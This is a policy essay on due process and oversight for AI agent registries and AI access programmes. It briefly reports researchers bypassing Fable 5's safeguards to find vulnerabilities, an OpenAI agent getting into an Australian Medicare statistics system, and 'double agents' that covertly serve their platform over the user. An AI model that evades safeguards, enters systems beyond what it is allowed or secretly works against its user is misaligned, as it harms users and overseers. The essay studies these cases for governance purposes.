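In the United States, a public authority that takes away a licence must usually give the holder a fair chance to object. The Supreme Court applied this rule to driving licences in *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a case that arose after a child rode her bicycle into the side of a clergyman's car. Georgia law suspended the licence and vehicle registration of an uninsured driver after an accident unless he put up security for the damages claimed. The driver could have a hearing, but it did not consider whether he was at fault. The Court held that a licence may be essential to earning a living, and that the state must give notice and a suitable hearing before suspending it, except in an emergency. Because the law was meant to secure payment of damages, the hearing had to consider whether the driver was likely to owe any.

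*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) provides a test for how much procedure is enough. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a review on paper, without a full hearing beforehand. The Court weighed three things:

- how much the decision matters to the person
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

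In Mathews v. Eldridge, the US Supreme Court decided that a chance to reply in writing was enough before Eldridge's disability benefits were stopped, because the question was mainly medical and he could have a full hearing later, with the missed benefits repaid if he won.

For AI agents, the test probably points to different procedures for suspension and revocation. An agent making two calls a second could make 172,800 calls while its deployer waited a day for a hearing. If the evidence of serious harm is good, the registrar can reasonably suspend first, explain why at once and hold a hearing within a few days. Stopping the agent removes the urgency, so the registrar should hear the deployer before revoking the registration. The first factor will vary by deployer, since the repair firm's owner can order brake pads herself for a week, but a company that serves all its customers through agents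 might not survive a week's suspension.

The federal Administrative Procedure Act also requires most agencies to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before they start proceedings to withdraw the licence, unless the breach is wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. None of these rules binds a private cloud provider, which owes the firm only what their contract and any special statute require. A firm that depends on its agent should therefore check that the contract includes a notice period and a way to complain before signing it.

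An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot appeal. The person named in the register entry usually can, but that may not be the person harmed by losing the system. If an accountant runs the agent for a repair firm and does not appeal, the firm still loses its agent. A statute should let both appeal, and let a vendor appeal when the registrar suspends its model. The vendor's customers are in a weaker position because the decision is not addressed to them, even though it may close their businesses.

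### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A sudden withdrawal in June 2026 raised several of these problems at once, although it concerned people's access to AI rather than an AI system's access to servers, accounts or tools.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

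On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, including Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

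The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. If his account is right, the company had at least received a warning.

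Anthropic had not needed a licence to offer the models, so the government had none to cancel. It imposed a new requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it must now obtain an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly common for chip equipment but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question exports the model, because the user never receives its weights or code. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to.

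Business customers had to act quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every program that called the suspended models, including tools that switched automatically to the newest version, and to keep records of any substitute. It also warned that a substitute model might need its own review, for example if the company had made promises to a client about how it would handle data.

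Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use the model, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its own lawyers. No court therefore decided whether a customer could challenge the order.

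The government first relaxed the controls on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a letter that allowed Anthropic's foreign staff, listed organisations and those organisations' foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often than before.

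The partial easing of 26 June was simpler to carry out than the original order because it named organisations, so Anthropic did not need to know the nationality of each person who worked there. An authority that wants to withdraw permission from only some users has to define those users by something the gatekeeper can check. Otherwise the gatekeeper must either shut everyone out or disobey. Collecting proof of nationality from every user in advance would solve this particular problem, but it would mean holding sensitive records on hundreds of millions of people in case a government one day asked for them.

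## Overseeing those who grant and refuse access

A company that holds proof of nationality for millions of users could lose the records or use them for another purpose, and the users might never find out. Those who control access therefore need an overseer, which could be a regulator, an independent auditor or a legislative committee.

### How gatekeepers go wrong

Some failures are easy to spot from a single complaint, but others show up only when an overseer compares many decisions.

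| Problem | How it might affect the bicycle-repair firm | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring its own agent | A marketplace offers its own AI agent faster delivery than the firm's agent | Identical orders get different prices or failure rates depending on whose agent sends them |
| Raising costs for small firms | The owner spends two days on forms that a large chain gives to its legal department | Small applicants give up partway through more often than large ones |
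| Collecting too much data | A shop wants a full bank statement before it accepts a $40 order | The gatekeeper cannot name the decision for which it needs each item |
| Refusing without reasons | A cloud provider tells the firm only that it is "ineligible" | Notices cite no specific ground, and many refusals change when a person looks again |
| Capture, when companies gain control of the body that should check them | Large vendors on a registry's board make every applicant buy a certificate that they sell | New rules mostly benefit board members' companies, and their competitors' refusal rates rise |
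| Hacking | A stranger registers an agent under the firm's name | Entries match no application, or working credentials appear that the registry never issued |

An overseer can test for favouritism by placing the same 1,000 orders through a platform's own agent and through an outside one. If the platform's agent fails 20 times and the outside agent 90 times, the platform should have to explain the gap. It may have a good explanation, such as a security check that the outside agent failed.

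This test will not show whether the platform's agent serves its user well. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes "double agents", which appear to help a shopper but work for the platform. The draft AI AGENT Act would require platforms to admit outside agents, forbid an agent to benefit its provider at the user's expense, and give users a record of what the agent did. Goodman thinks checking an agent's loyalty is a very hard technical problem. She adds that the European Union has struggled to make Meta and Apple meet a comparable duty to admit outside services.

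Capture is harder to prove than favouritism, because a rule that suits large companies may also be a good rule. The registry can help detect hacking by telling registrants about every change to their entries. The overseer also needs its own copy of the records, since an intruder may alter the registry's.

Victims who depend on someone else's records may learn of a break-in very late. McMullen reports in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that an OpenAI agent got into the system behind Australia's Medicare statistics site in June 2026. The agency responsible learned of this in September, when OpenAI told them.

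### Public registries, private schemes and licensed regulators

A government can run a registry itself, leave it to private schemes, or license private regulators to run it under government supervision. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed regulators for AI developers, and the idea could be adapted to registries.

| | Public registry | Private scheme | Licensed private regulator |
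|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Can be independent of industry, but may face political pressure | Its owner or members write the rules | Earns its fees from the companies it checks |
| Speed | Often needs legislation or consultation to change its rules | Can change its rules in days | Can update its methods without new legislation |
| Reach | Everyone the law covers, within one country | Only those who join, though in any country | Every company that must choose a regulator, within one country |
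| Accountability | Courts and the legislature | Contracts, and customers who can leave | The government can withdraw its licence |

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government decides what result it wants and licenses several competing regulators to achieve it. Each company chooses one of them, and that regulator writes the technical rules the company must follow. If this plan were applied to agents, the government might require registrars to refuse no more than one honest applicant in 1,000 and to ensure that 99 per cent of registrants can be reached at the address they gave. Registrars could then compete to meet these targets cheaply.

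Hadfield wants to correct what she calls a democratic deficit, in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable with little input from government. She also thinks private regulators can keep up with AI better than civil servants. But a company has a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, and a government that lacks expertise may not notice. The government would need to test the results itself, for example by sending each registrar some false applications.

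The best arrangement probably combines a public registry with licensed testing bodies. The registry should record who is responsible for each agent, since private schemes bind only their members. The licensed bodies could test the software, which changes too quickly for most ministries to keep up with. The draft AI AGENT Act divides the work roughly this way between the Federal Trade Commission and independent certifiers.

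### The Emirates' control tower

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has chosen a central system for its government's agents. On 14 October 2026, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, said the country already had an "Agent Control Tower" to which every deployed agent must connect. *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), published by the state news agency WAM, confirms the remark and adds that both AI agents and humans carry out audits.

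Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* quotes him at greater length. In this version he says that the tower logs each agent's actions and reasoning. The audits are meant to catch agents that exceed their authority. He also limits the requirement to the federal government, so a repair firm in Dubai would not have to connect its agent. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* likewise warns against assuming that the country's new AI authority has enforcement powers over private companies.

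Gulf News reports that Al Olama said the institution deploying an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen. WAM attributes the statement to Gabon's digital minister, who spoke on the same panel. Without a written rule, it would be unsafe to treat the statement as Emirati policy.

Al Olama told the panel that some use of AI was tolerable in about 70 per cent of federal services, and that the government was not considering agents for the riskier 30 per cent. He called any effect on a person's livelihood a red line. But the government's first agents already work on tax auditing, and a tax bill can force a small business to close. Whether such an agent crosses his red line depends on how much it decides before an official looks at the case. The agent's log should record this.

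The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority's weak point is independence, because the people responsible for spreading AI also police it. The authority leads the national AI strategy and ensures that federal bodies comply with AI standards, according to a government announcement carried by Zawya, *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. It reports to the Cabinet, and Al Olama chairs it. An auditor who reported to someone else would have less reason to overlook a failure.

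The published targets also concentrate on growth. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy to bring AI agents into half of government operations and at least halve the time those operations take. Another target is to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent. None of the targets WAM lists concerns how often the control tower stops an agent or how long that takes.

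Central logging should make it much easier to investigate a mistake, because an auditor can follow one case through several ministries. It also creates a valuable target for hackers, since the logs may contain citizens' tax and health details. A model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it did, so auditors should give more weight to the record of its actions.

### Who reviews a refusal by an AI company

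OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing govern people's access to AI capabilities rather than AI agents' access to servers, accounts or tools. They still show what happens when a private company writes the criteria, checks the evidence and refuses applicants.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which use its Mythos model to find security flaws. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that new partners must meet security criteria set by Anthropic. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gives priority in later rounds to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

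These choices also affect organisations outside the programme, which may be running software with the same flaws. In May, according to Quartz (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that contracts should not stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. An overseer should therefore review the terms a company imposes on the organisations it admits, as well as its refusals.

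Other applicants can use a separate scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. In October the scheme went from one level of access to three.

| Tier | Purpose | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Protecting systems and analysing attacks | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer in October |
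| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | None |

The criteria are specific enough for an outsider to assess. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can rely on a recognised accreditation or on public credit for a recent discovery. A smaller firm without such proof must, among other things, have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A skilled tester who works alone could not qualify this way. Anthropic may have a good reason for requiring two testers, since a colleague makes misuse harder to hide, but an overseer should ask whether the rule reduces misuse or mainly excludes small firms.

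An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application. The US government helps review applications for the top tier. This adds a second opinion, but it also gives the government a say in who uses the company's strongest tools. In June, the same government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

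According to the support guidance for OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak Access, applicants who fail verification cannot retry or appeal, and support staff can neither change the result nor explain it. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. Some users could apply again, but with no guarantee of regaining access.

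In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant writes that he passed the identity check but still could not get access, although Anthropic had accepted him at once and OpenAI had accepted a colleague on his team. His account is unverified, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not disclose. But neither he nor an outsider can find out whether the cause was a software fault or a deliberate refusal.

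Biometric Update notes that such programmes lack independent oversight. Companies can object that fully explaining a refusal would teach attackers how to pass the check. An outside reviewer could address this by reading the whole file in confidence and telling the applicant only the type of problem, such as an employer the company could not confirm. The reviewer would also need the power to order a new decision.

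### Proving one fact without showing the file

Companies that check identity tend to collect whole documents when they need a single fact. For Defense Access, for example, an individual has to show Anthropic a government photo ID and may also have to take a selfie. Privacy-preserving credentials let someone prove a fact without revealing the record behind it. The repair firm could use one like this:

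1. The registry checks the firm's details and gives it a digitally signed credential that contains them.
2. Before accepting a $250 order, a shop asks whether a registered firm has authorised the agent to spend that much.
3. The firm's software uses the credential to calculate a proof that the answer is yes. The proof contains neither the firm's name nor its spending limit.
4. The shop checks the proof with the registry's public key. If someone has invented or altered the credential, the check fails.

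A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. McMullen, whose company sells security software for AI agents, argues that governments should plan for such proofs from the start, because most decisions require only one fact and systems are hard to change once they are in place.

A shop can work out the firm's limit from a series of proofs, even though each proof alone hides it. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, the shop can find it with ten yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the limit is above $512, because each answer halves the remaining range. The firm's software should therefore answer only about orders that its agent has placed.

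The proof is also only as reliable as the registry's record, so it would not expose a fraudster who had registered under the repair firm's name. The shop will usually learn who the firm is anyway, because it needs an address to deliver the brake pads.

Checking whether a credential is still valid creates another leak. If the shop asks the registry about each order, the registry learns where the firm shops. The shop can avoid this by downloading a list of withdrawn credentials every hour, but it may then learn of a withdrawal up to an hour late.

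These credentials would have been more useful to Anthropic in June, when it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. With a credential from their own government, users could have proved their nationality without giving Anthropic a copy of their passports. But people without one would still have lost access, some users might have lent theirs to others, and no credential could have settled whether the order was justified.

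### When an agent acts in another country

Suppose Canada and Japan both required agents to register, and the repair firm registered its agent in Canada. When the agent orders parts from a Japanese shop, the shop's software must be able to read the Canadian credential. Japanese law must also accept Canadian registration, or the firm will have to register the agent again in Japan. If Canada later removes the agent from its register, the news has to reach Japan. And if the firm does not pay, the shop needs a way to get the firm's name from the Canadian registry, which may require a Canadian court order.

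Technical standards can solve the first of these problems and help notify others of a withdrawal. The other problems need laws or agreements between governments. Without them, a firm cannot assume that registration at home counts abroad, and should follow the rules of the country where its agent does business.

Under automatic recognition, a dishonest deployer could register in whichever country checks least. Japan could reduce this risk by recognising only registries that publish their error rates and keeping the power to suspend recognition if those rates rise.

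Standards bodies had begun work on AI agents by December 2026. In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, launched a group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents with the backing of 54 governments. The group's specifications go to the ITU's security standards group, which has increased its projects on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. Developing countries have a voice there, since 29 of the 42 national delegations at the security group's June meeting came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. But a standard alone cannot oblige anyone to use it or penalize those who don't.

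The political work is less advanced. In September, 22 leaders called on governments to coordinate standards and explore an international institution that could verify compliance. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. Five days later Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, and 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by 23 November urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. The Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update points out that even a convention would not settle whether one country must accept another's evaluations or whether an international body could enforce anything.

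Some governments may import a whole system before any of this is settled. The UAE has set up a company, TAMM Global, to license its AI government platform to other states. McMullen advises governments to keep control of the "trust root", the keys on which every other identity check depends. If a foreign supplier held those keys, it might be able to cut off a government's AI agents during a dispute.

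### What an overseer should publish

An overseer should publish the same few figures every year, so that people can see whether a registry is improving. The results below are for an invented registry.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Registered agents divided by the estimated number that should be | 300,000 of 400,000, or 75% | Nobody knows exactly how many unregistered agents exist |
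| Wrongful refusals | Mistakes found in a random sample of refusals | 60 of 500, or 12% | A small sample gives only a rough estimate |
| Time to revoke | From the decision until the last known business confirms that it refuses the agent | Half within 20 seconds; the slowest 1% took over 4 hours | An average hides the slow cases, which may do the most harm |
| Appeals upheld | Successful appeals divided by appeals decided | 80 of 200, or 40% | Most people who receive a wrong refusal may never appeal |
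| Cost per registrant | The fee plus the value of the registrant's own time | $20 + $40 = $60 | Adding the registry's budget as well would count the fees twice |

Suppose this registry refused 20,000 applications in the year. The sample suggests that about 2,400 of these refusals were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 1,800 to 3,000. Only 80 applicants won an appeal, so appeals corrected about one mistake in 30. A registry that cited its few successful appeals as evidence of accuracy would be hiding most of its errors. The overseer, not the registry, should draw the sample, because a registry could choose easy cases.

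Averages can also hide unfair treatment. The overseer should publish refusals and costs separately for small and large firms. Where the gatekeeper runs its own agents, the overseer should also publish separate figures for those agents and their competitors. AI companies could publish similar figures for their access programmes. Anthropic's two-day target for reviews is helpful to applicants, but publishing how long its reviews actually take would help them more.

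A registry that accepted every application without checking could do well on all five measures, because coverage would rise, wrongful refusals would disappear and costs would fall. The overseer should therefore also send in false applications each year and publish how many the registry accepted.
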